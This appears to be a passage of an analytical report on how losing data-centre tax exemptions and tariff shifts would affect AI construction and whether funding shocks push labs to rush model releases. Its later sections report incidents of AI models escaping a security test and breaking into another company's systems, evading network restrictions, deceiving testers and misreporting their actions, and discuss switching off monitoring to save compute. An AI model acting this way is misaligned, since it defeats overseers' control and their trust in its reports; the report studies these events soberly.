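When Congress restored the credit, it also changed the eligibility rule. Wind farms previously had to be running by the deadline, but now developers only had to start building or spend 5 percent of the cost by then, as EIA's *Wind power capacity additions expected to increase in last quarter of 2014* (2014) explains. Developers therefore had little reason to finish projects in 2013 and a strong reason to start them. By December they had a record of more than 12,000 megawatts under construction. They had begun 10,900 of those in the last three months, according to Green Building Advisor's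 *Wind Energy Hits a High Note*.

The credit expired again at the end of 2013, but this time installations rose. Developers expected to complete almost 5,000 megawatts in 2014 and another 11,000 in 2015, because projects already under way kept the credit. This delayed the effect of the expiry by at least two years. The US chip credit, which expires this December, has the same 5 percent rule, so the number of chip factories that open in 2027 will be a poor measure of how much the industry needs the credit. The number of new construction starts will be a better measure.

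### Spain's solar cuts

Spain paid solar plants a guaranteed price far above the market price for electricity. In 2008 developers installed over 2,600 megawatts there, about half of the world total (Greentech Media, *Spain's Renewable Energy Odyssey*). The government then limited support to 500 megawatts of new plants a year and cut the guaranteed price by about 30 percent. Installations fell to 70 megawatts in 2009, by the industry association's count (Energia.gr, *Spain Photovoltaic Installations Plunge in 09 as Rules Change*). Green Giraffe's *Sun rising again* gives a figure of 44 megawatts.

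Both figures are less than a sixth of the new limit, so the limit can't explain the whole collapse. Officials were slow to approve projects under the new procedures, and Renewable Energy Magazine's *Incredible growth in Spanish solar energy market* also describes recession and scarce finance. During the 2008 rush, developers had built projects that they would otherwise have built later. The rush also left some developers unable to pay for panels they had ordered, according to Greentech Media's *Spain Installed More Than 3GW of Solar in 2008*.

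In 2010 the Spanish government moved to cut subsidies for solar plants that were already running. Rumours of retroactive cuts froze new investment that May, according to IISD's *Fiscal deficit forces Spain to slash renewable energy subsidies*. The government then planned to pay existing plants for only 1,250 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt of capacity, or 1,644 if their panels tracked the sun, pv magazine (2010) reported. A plant with fixed panels that produced 1,500 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt would have lost a sixth of its subsidised revenue. If loan payments and running costs took 90 percent of its revenue before the cut, the owner could no longer have covered them.

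Installations had recovered to roughly 400 megawatts in 2010 but fell to about 20 by 2014. Green Giraffe, which advises renewable-energy investors, says the market stayed flat for about ten years and mostly blames retroactive changes. But Spain also suspended all support for new plants in 2012, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from lost trust and how much from the lack of subsidy.

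### Why AI firms would react less

Subsidies made up a large part of wind and solar developers' income. A wind farm that sold power for 4 cents and received a 2.3-cent credit got more than a third of its income from the credit. Spanish solar plants depended on subsidies even more, receiving over €2.6 billion in 2009 for supplying 2 percent of the country's electricity, while wind farms there received €600 million for supplying 18 percent. A sales tax exemption, by contrast, lowers the cost of a data centre's equipment but doesn't provide any of its revenue.

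Waiting also costs AI firms more than it costs wind developers. A wind developer that expected Congress to restore the credit could delay building and lose only a few months of electricity sales. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre $543 million over its life, while losing typical state tax incentives costs it $338 million. An AI firm would therefore lose more by waiting a year for a state to restore its exemption than by paying the tax.

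The comparison with Spanish solar holds better for retroactive cuts. A bill such as SB 293 in Texas, which would end existing exemptions, could make lenders doubt other states' promises too. Borrowers would then pay more for loans even in states that kept their exemptions. This would mainly affect developers and young cloud companies, which rely on loans as the Spanish solar plants did.

### Four shocks to one data centre

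The research organisation Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. It turns an upfront cost into a yearly one by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, which covers both wear and the return investors require. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, which wear out quickly, and 0.13 for the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the upfront cost of such a site at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The yearly costs are then:

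hardware: $30 billion × 0.24 = $7.2 billion

building and power equipment: $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion

electricity: 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours × 8.34 cents = $0.6 billion

The electricity figure assumes that the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. The total is about $9.6 billion a year, compared with $8.5 billion in Epoch AI's full cost model.

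The table applies each shock to the $9.6 billion. The tax rate is 6.5 percent, close to the Texas rate. The borrowing calculation assumes the owner borrows the entire $44 billion at 8 percent instead of 7 and repays it in equal yearly amounts, over five years for the hardware and 15 years for the rest.

| Shock | Extra cost at the start | Extra cost per year | Rise in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
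| Sales tax exemption ends | $1.95 billion | $468 million | 4.9% |
| Hardware prices rise 10% | $3 billion | $720 million | 7.5% |
| Electricity price rises 25% | none | $148 million | 1.5% |
| Electricity price doubles | none | $591 million | 6.1% |
| Interest rate rises by one percentage point | none | $295 million | 3.1% |

Losing the exemption therefore costs about as much as a 6.5 percent rise in hardware prices, a 79 percent rise in electricity prices, or a 1.6 percentage point rise in the interest rate on a loan that covers the whole project. Higher interest rates would barely affect a hyperscaler that paid cash, though its investors might also want a higher return.

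Collins (2026) warns in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that losing exemptions could raise costs by upwards of 7 percent. That is about right for the cost of hardware where the tax rate is 7 percent, but the total cost of a data centre rises by less. For example, a 6.5 percent tax on $30 billion of hardware adds 4.4 percent to the cost of a $44 billion data centre.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues got similar results in the Carnegie study with a different method. They calculated how much each change would reduce the value of a 100-megawatt data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. Adding up the yearly costs above over 12 years, at the study's 6 percent discount rate and after the tax deduction, gives a loss of about $310 million from ending the sales tax exemption. The study's figure for losing all typical state incentives is $338 million. For a doubling of electricity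 prices, the same calculation gives a loss of $391 million, compared with $441 million in the study.

The study's estimate for tariffs looks too low. It assumes a 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with sellers passing 60 percent of it on to buyers, and estimates a loss of $172 million. Those assumptions imply a 12 percent price rise, which on $3 billion of hardware would add $360 million to the first purchase alone. The study probably applies the tariff to only part of the equipment.

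Revenue affects the data centre's value more than any of these costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that 5 percent more revenue would raise that value by 8.5 percent, or about $850 million. If lost revenue has the same effect in reverse, a 2 percent fall would lower the value as much as losing all typical state tax incentives. A slump in demand for AI would therefore reduce construction far more than repealing the incentives would.

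### From higher costs to cancelled projects

*Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, estimates how many projects a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would stop. Hardware accounts for 78 percent of data-centre spending, and companies import about 80 percent of that hardware, so the tariff would raise total costs by 15.6 percent (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25).

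| Builder | Share of planned US spending | Share of that spending delayed, moved abroad or cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers using their own money | 60% | 10% |
| Developers and AI-focused cloud companies | 30% | 40% |
| Others | 10% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

CCIA expects the developers to cut back four times as much as hyperscalers because the developers borrow heavily. Their shareholders typically expect returns of 11 to 19 percent, and the extra cost would use up most of the margin that makes the projects worthwhile. CCIA cites the March 2026 cancellation of a 600-megawatt project at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as an example of how fragile these projects are. The project was short of financing, although no tariff applied to it.

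The percentages in the last column are assumptions by CCIA, which is lobbying against the tariff. They include projects that companies would move abroad or postpone beyond 2030, so the share of projects lost for good would be smaller.

CCIA estimates that a smaller cost increase of 6.2 percent would affect about 10 percent of planned spending, which is within the 5 to 16 percent range estimated earlier from research on tax and investment. Ending every state sales tax exemption would raise costs by a similar amount, about 5.9 percent, because the average rate of 7.52 percent would apply to 78 percent of spending. So even an industry group with a reason to exaggerate the effect expects most construction to survive a shock of that size.

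### What happened to prices in 2026

AI firms have already had a much larger price shock this year. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张* (2026) reports estimates from the market researcher TrendForce for DRAM, the main working memory in servers. Contract prices rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, and TrendForce expected a rise of about 20 percent in the fourth:

1.80 × 1.40 × 1.20 = 3.02

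Prices would therefore triple in nine months. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a lower TrendForce forecast for conventional DRAM. Under that forecast, prices would rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter and still end up about 2.8 to 2.9 times as high. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that in November TrendForce predicted slower increases for 2027, with rises of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter and no more than 5 percent a quarter in the second half.

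Firms responded by spending more. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. It expected memory to take 47 percent of the total this year and 68 percent next year. If spending in 2025 was 100, these forecasts imply:

| Year | Total | Memory | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
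| 2026 | 198 | 93 | 105 |
| 2027 | 297 | 202 | 95 |

If TrendForce is right, spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9 percent in 2027 while total spending rises by half. A price shock can therefore slow the growth of computing power even when companies announce record budgets. But memory became expensive partly because AI firms wanted so much of it, so their willingness to pay doesn't prove that they would react the same way to a tax, which raises costs whether or not demand is growing.

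Electricity prices have had a much smaller effect. If a 1-gigawatt data centre's electricity rate rose by 10 percent, roughly as much as US household rates have risen since 2024, its annual bill would rise by $59 million, or 0.6 percent of its total cost. Virginia's new electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the same site $78 million a year, a sixth of what it would lose without the sales tax exemption.

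In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that data centres slightly lowered average electricity prices from 2015 to 2024, because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. They warn that power shortages could reverse this effect, but until 2024, at least, the growth of data centres is not clearly to blame for higher household bills.

### The tariff exemption

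Data centres are mostly exempt from tariffs that could have been the largest cost increase of 2026. In January the Trump administration put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those for US data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the exemption let companies import $143.2 billion of processing units almost free of the tariff in the first half of the year. Companies building data centres do pay tariffs on metals. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies study partly funded by CCIA, finds that these mainly affect structural steel and cooling equipment, not servers.

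The tariff exemption is a large form of public support. A 25 percent tariff on the 80 percent of hardware that companies import would add $6 billion to the upfront cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre and $1.44 billion to its annual costs. That is about three times the cost of losing a state sales tax exemption. The tariff would apply nationwide, so firms couldn't avoid it by building in another state, and the president could impose it without a vote in Congress.

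In August the administration was considering wider tariffs that could cover servers, according to Mint's *Trump administration weighs semiconductor tariffs; tech industry warns of AI setback*. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimated in October, using the same method as before, that ending the exemption would put $900 billion of investment from 2027 to 2031 at risk. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reported that in late November the administration proposed tariffs on goods from more than a dozen countries but exempted servers and chips. A separate decision on wider chip tariffs was still pending the next day, according to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. Officials have talked about phasing in any new tariff, which would give firms time to adjust but also a reason to import servers early.

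### What slows a cutback

A firm can stop planning new data centres in a day, but reducing its existing commitments takes much longer. A hyperscaler that stops building its own sites still has to pay rent as developers finish the buildings covered by the leases that the Federal Reserve counted. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical US data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation. Computing power could therefore keep growing for a year or two after firms cut their plans, while suppliers of chips and construction equipment would lose orders much sooner.

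Many customers also sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which require them to pay for compute whether or not they use it. Suppose an AI lab agrees to buy $1 billion of compute a year for five years, and its sales then fall by 30 percent. The lab still owes $1 billion a year, so it saves nothing by leaving chips idle. The cloud company keeps its income and can continue to pay its lenders. The contract therefore delays a cutback for as long as the lab can pay.

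If the lab runs out of money, the contract can make the cutback sharper, because the cloud company loses years of expected income at once. VietNamNet's *Choáng váng trước số tiền khổng lồ*, citing the Financial Times, reported in February that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion in future cloud contracts. That is about $281 billion from one loss-making customer. Microsoft has other income, but a young cloud company with one main customer might default.

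A firm has less reason to cancel a half-built project than a planned one. Suppose a firm has spent $10 billion on a data centre that will cost $44 billion in total, and falling demand reduces the value of the finished site to $38 billion. The firm would not start the project now, but finishing it costs only another $34 billion, so it should finish. A new 6.5 percent sales tax on the hardware would raise the remaining cost to about $36 billion, and finishing would still make sense.

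The firm has more freedom to cut back than a wind developer with half-built turbines, because chips account for most of the cost and arrive near the end of construction. If the finished site would be worth only $30 billion, the firm could complete the building and leave it without servers until demand recovered. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this freedom to shrink as more operators sign long contracts with chip designers and agree to delivery dates in advance.

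### What speeds it up

Loans secured on chips can force a company to cut back quickly. Suppose a cloud company owes $600 million on servers that it could sell for $900 million. If demand falls and second-hand prices drop by 40 percent, the servers are worth $540 million, less than the loan. The lender may demand more cash or refuse to renew the loan. If several companies then sell servers to raise money, prices fall further and more loans exceed the value of the servers securing them.

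Higher prices for new servers protect lenders on existing loans. If memory becomes scarce or a new tariff makes imports more expensive, servers already in the country are worth more as collateral. But the company then has more difficulty paying for its next purchase. A price shock would therefore tend to slow expansion, while a fall in demand could force companies to sell servers they already own.

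Losing a tax break falls between these two cases. It makes future servers more expensive without reducing what customers pay for compute, so it should rarely cause a default by itself. The danger is greater for a developer that has arranged a loan but not yet bought the equipment, because its lender may not cover the new tax. Delays are also risky for such firms because interest builds up while they wait, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that financing deals can collapse as a result.

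### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, four of the biggest AI builders, together lost $900 billion of market value on October 29, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent in one session.

The companies kept spending. Their AI-related capital spending was $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and they expected another $232 billion in the fourth. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI stock sell-off* and The Ritz Herald's *Amazon, Alphabet and Intel Drop as AI Spending Spooks Markets* (2026) describe the plans of each:

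| Company | Plan for 2026 | Plan for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cut slightly | Faster growth |
| Alphabet | Kept spending heavily | Significant increase |
| Amazon | Kept at about $220 billion | Significant increase |
| Meta | Kept spending heavily | "Aggressive" investment |

Microsoft was the only one to cut its 2026 figure. It was also the only one still covering its capital spending from operating cash, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the cut.

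This is a weaker test than it seems, because the companies announced most of these plans with the results that set off the fall. Investors were partly reacting to the plans, and the companies had not yet had time to react to investors. Better evidence comes from an earlier fall in February 2026, when big technology firms lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a week. At the time, the leading companies planned to invest about $660 billion in AI over the year, according to Anews' *Major US tech shares see over $1 trillion wiped off this week* (2026). By November, Hargreaves Lansdown put expected capital spending for the companies it follows at $781 billion. The two figures may not cover the same companies, but spending clearly didn't fall.

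Strong sales help to explain why. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google. Chatham House predicted in December 2025 that AI companies might shrink and raise prices if the bubble burst. A fall in share prices while sales are growing this fast is a poor test of that prediction.

Subsidies seem to have played little or no part in the October fall. The analysts quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* blamed weak search advertising at Alphabet, disappointing retail sales at Amazon and the debt Amazon would need for its data centres. Hargreaves Lansdown adds high oil prices, bond yields and worry about the midterm elections. Some of that worry may have been about future policy on data centres, but neither account mentions lost tax breaks.

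A further fall in share prices could affect construction more than February's did, because the companies now need more outside money. Epoch AI estimated in June that the five largest builders' capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 percent, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Alphabet has sought $85 billion from shareholders, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. After a 13 percent fall in its share price, a company has to issue about 15 percent more shares to raise the same amount. The companies' next spending forecasts, due with their results in early 2027, will be their first since the autumn fall.

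## Would a cutback push AI firms to release models too early?

Nobody has traced a rushed AI release to the loss of government support. The worry rests on an argument about incentives, but the opposite argument is about as plausible, because a firm with less money trains fewer models and may have more to lose from a bad one. Research on airlines and workplaces suggests that tight finances make firms somewhat less careful. Among AI firms, however, the clearest report of shortened testing comes from a time when money was easy to raise.

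### How lost funding could shorten testing

An AI lab that loses funding can't cut its costs quickly, because it must still pay for the compute it has contracted for. It needs more revenue soon, and the fastest source may be a model it has trained but not finished testing. The lab can release the model after fewer tests, or sell customers compute it would have used for testing.

OpenAI's automated monitoring, which checks what its models do when they use tools, adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A lab that spends $1 billion on such activity, excluding monitoring, could free about $200 million of compute by switching the monitoring off.

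A cash shortage can lead a lab to release a model it would otherwise keep testing. Suppose each month of delay costs a lab $400 million in profit, and an extra month of testing lowers the chance of a harmful failure by two percentage points. If a failure would cost $30 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the extra month is worth $600 million, so the lab waits. But if the lab is so short of cash that it would give up $1.60 later for a dollar today, losing $400 million now is as bad for it as losing $640 million later. That is more than the extra month is worth, so the lab releases the model.

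Losing a tax break would affect most labs indirectly, through the cloud companies and data center developers that supply their compute. A lab would notice only if its supplier raised prices or cut capacity, and existing contracts may prevent both for years.

### How it could slow releases instead

Training a large model takes a lot of compute, so a lab with less money trains fewer models or takes longer over each one. Fewer releases could leave more time to test each model. If a lab's testers can do 12 months of work a year, they can spend two months on each of six models or three months on each of four. This assumes that the lab keeps its testers. The slowdown also wouldn't begin immediately, because a shortage of compute can't delay a model that the lab has already trained. Any rush would therefore probably come in the first months after the loss of funding, and any slowdown later.

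Weaker rivals might also drop out, which would give the leaders less reason to hurry. But some rivals don't depend on outside money. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta, which was speeding up and can pay for AI from its advertising sales.

A harmful release can cost a cash-poor firm more than a rich one. In the example above, a lab with large reserves could pay the $30 billion and carry on, but a lab without them might collapse if investors refused to help. If that lab was worth $500 billion, the extra month of testing would be worth $10 billion to its owners, compared with the $640 million cost of waiting. But if a lab close to bankruptcy is worth only $20 billion, its owners can't lose more than that. The extra month is then worth $400 million to them, which is less than the cost of waiting, so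 they release the model. A moderate loss of funding could therefore make a valuable lab more careful, but a severe loss could lead it to release a model too early.

### What a funding shock changes in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which teams can win by skimping on safety. The model makes five assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
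- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. A high µ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

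Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ for each unit of safety given up, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is extra risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team wins anyway. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of a disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

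| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In these examples, the race is more dangerous when there are more teams and when they know more about one another. With full information, the leader only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second team. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

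The model doesn't include money, so the effect of a funding shock depends on which variable it changes. If two of five teams leave and the others know nothing about anyone's capability, the danger falls from 60 to 33 percent. But if all five stay and become more desperate to win, e rises, and an increase from 0.5 to 1 would raise the danger from 20 to 60 percent.

A shock can also change the leader's advantage. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, e is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.6, which gives a 60 percent chance of success. If the shock lowers the leader's capability by 0.2, that chance drops to 40 percent. If it lowers the second team's capability by 0.2 instead, the chance rises to 80 percent. The shock would therefore make the race more dangerous if the leading lab depended on outside investors and its closest rival could fund itself from other profits.

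These percentages are not forecasts for actual AI firms. In the model, the race ends with the first powerful AI, whereas labs now release several AI systems a year and can restrict access to one that causes trouble. The model also leaves out regulators and customers, who can punish a careless firm.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the price of compute. Each lab divides its compute between performance and safety:

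performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a model safe as its performance improves. For identical labs, more expensive compute increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

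If α = β = 0.5 and every lab halves both uses of compute, an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 83 percent when θ is 1.5 and falls to about 77 percent when θ is 0.5. Losing a tax break would have a much smaller effect. If ending every state sales tax exemption cut compute by 5 percent, the lower of the earlier estimates, the chance would rise or fall by only about 0.2 percentage points.

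Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidizing a single lab can reduce the danger if the subsidy is very large, because the lab gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make the race riskier. When performance and safety conflict strongly, helping a lab that is behind narrows the gap and encourages both competitors to take less care over safety. In that case, withdrawing support from weaker labs could make the race safer. But labs in the model can't leave the race or run out of cash, so it can't capture the desperation that the rushed-release argument depends on.

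### Airlines with thin profits

The airline industry offers some of the best evidence on whether financial pressure makes a dangerous product less safe. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax) in the previous year. She adjusted for factors such as flight length, the airline's experience, and whether it flew in Alaska or abroad.

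A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with an average accident rate in the 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines have good managers who produce both profits and safety.

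The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. There was no clear link among the largest airlines, perhaps because federal inspectors watched them more closely.

Later research complicates the result. Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, according to BYU's announcement of the findings. For every 10 percent that an airline deviated from its target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. Caskey and Ozel found a similar pattern in workplace injuries, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle. Injury rates were higher at companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that beat them comfortably or missed them completely.

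Both studies suggest that firms take the most risks when a small saving would let them reach a target. An AI lab slightly behind its revenue forecast before a stock market listing could be more likely to rush a release than one that has lost much of its funding.

### Workplaces short of cash

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts. The main sample covers 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 firms. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year, relative to the average rate. Injuries had no such link with debt taken on later, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

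They then examined three events that changed some firms' cash flow but not others':

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Injuries fell at firms that had foreign profits.
- In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis made it hard to replace loans that were falling due. Injuries rose at firms with a lot of such debt.
- Oil prices rose and fell sharply during the 2000s. When they rose, injuries fell at the non-oil workplaces of oil producers.

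The three events imply that injuries fall by 8.4 to 11.9 percent when cash flow rises by one standard deviation, or 14.6 percent of a firm's assets. The crisis test is the weakest, because the two groups of firms differed in several ways and their injury rates were already on different trends. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. Even so, a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

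The 2004 tax change is the closest parallel to a lost tax break, because the law itself changed how much cash companies had. Suppose a cloud company with $10 billion of assets buys $3 billion of servers a year and loses a 6.25 percent sales tax exemption. It would pay an extra $187.5 million a year, or 1.9 percent of its assets. If the results for workplace injuries applied, its injury rate would rise by about 1 to 1.5 percent.

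Cohn and Wardlaw's findings on injuries apply better to an AI lab's monitoring and the thoroughness of its tests than to its release dates. Injuries depend on thousands of small decisions about maintenance, training and supervision that outsiders rarely see, whereas the release date of a major AI model is a single decision by senior managers, and the public sees the result. A lab under pressure might keep its schedule and run weaker tests.

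Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become less safe after a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more control. But the AI firms that rely most on loans are young cloud companies, which mostly don't decide when to release the leading models.

The airline results are a better guide to the direction of the effect on AI labs than to its size. Labs have wide freedom over how much they test, as Rose's smaller airlines probably did over maintenance, but there is no comparable record of accidents for labs. Labs also have some legal duties that don't shrink with their budgets. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its safety practices meet requirements in California and the European Union.

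### Testing times at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its most powerful models to days. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

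According to the reports, competition led OpenAI to shorten testing. The company was worth $300 billion at the time and had no trouble finding investors, so a lab can shorten testing without losing funding. Faster, automated tests could account for part of the drop in testing time, but they wouldn't explain why the testers found the tests less thorough.

Competition also affects OpenAI's release rules. The 2025 update no longer ruled out releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which cites Fortune. If one lab rushed out a model because it was short of money, richer rivals might relax their standards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.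 The people responsible for revenue therefore also have the main say over releases, though a board committee oversees them.

### Delayed models in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI also postponed a model in July 2025 to run more safety checks. Anyone would be able to download the model, and Sam Altman said the company could not take it back once it was out, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

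The delays became more serious in 2026. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one stage of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security reports that the new security measures caused significant costs and delays.

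On September 20, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that tests had found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

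OpenAI gave up revenue by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence against a simple version of the argument that financial pressure makes firms release models too early. But OpenAI had other models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had released GPT-6 Astra and two related models earlier that month. A lab with nothing else to offer would have lost more revenue by waiting.

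In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. The delays followed security failures and test results, and OpenAI has not linked any delay to its finances. They show that a loss-making lab can slow down for safety, but not that having less money makes it slow down.

### Investors and revenue targets

OpenAI was under financial pressure before it shelved the model. In April 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly warned that the company could afford its future compute only if revenue grew faster, according to Techzine's *OpenAI is underperforming relative to its own expectations* (2026). The company had missed several targets and was preparing to go public. It responded partly by cutting back less important projects.

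Sales had jumped after the release of GPT-6 in September, so OpenAI was under fairly little financial pressure when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That pressure has since increased. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. OpenAI has also reduced the size of its latest funding round and hopes to list its shares next year. Anthropic, its main rival, has just raised $81 billion from its own listing.

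OpenAI has reserves, with more than $130 billion reported on its balance sheet at the end of September. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. If OpenAI could spend the whole $130 billion and its losses stayed the same, the money would last more than two years. But its losses may grow because it has promised to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, or about $188 billion a year if spread evenly over four years.

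As a rough estimate, if OpenAI's suppliers lost every state sales tax exemption and passed on the full cost, about 5 percent, OpenAI would pay about $9 billion more a year. Its revenue is already about $12 billion a year below its forecast, so losing the exemptions would add slightly less financial pressure than the current shortfall does. The actual increase would probably be smaller because existing contracts may limit what suppliers can pass on.

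A lab may also gain little revenue by hurrying a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, although that short gap doesn't show that it rushed the testing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, connects the model's weak reception with the reportedly stalled growth. If customers won't pay more for a new model, releasing it early does little to solve a shortage of cash.

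### How to test for rushed releases

Researchers would need to know when each lab finished training a model, when testers received the final version, and when customers first got access. They would also need the amount of compute and staff time that went into testing, because a lab can weaken its tests without moving the release date. The two arguments predict different changes after a loss of funding:

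| Measure | Lost funding causes a rush | Lost funding slows the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Days from the end of training to release | Fall | Stay the same or rise |
| Compute and staff time for testing each model | Fall | Stay the same or rise |
| New models per year | Stay the same or rise at first | Fall |
| Serious faults found only after release | Rise | Stay the same or fall |

A useful study would compare labs whose suppliers lost tax breaks with labs whose suppliers did not, much as Cohn and Wardlaw compared firms before and after the 2004 tax change. It would also need the dates of funding rounds, missed revenue targets and new compute contracts, because otherwise researchers might blame a tax change for rushed releases that investors caused. They would also have to treat long safety pauses, like those of 2026, separately.

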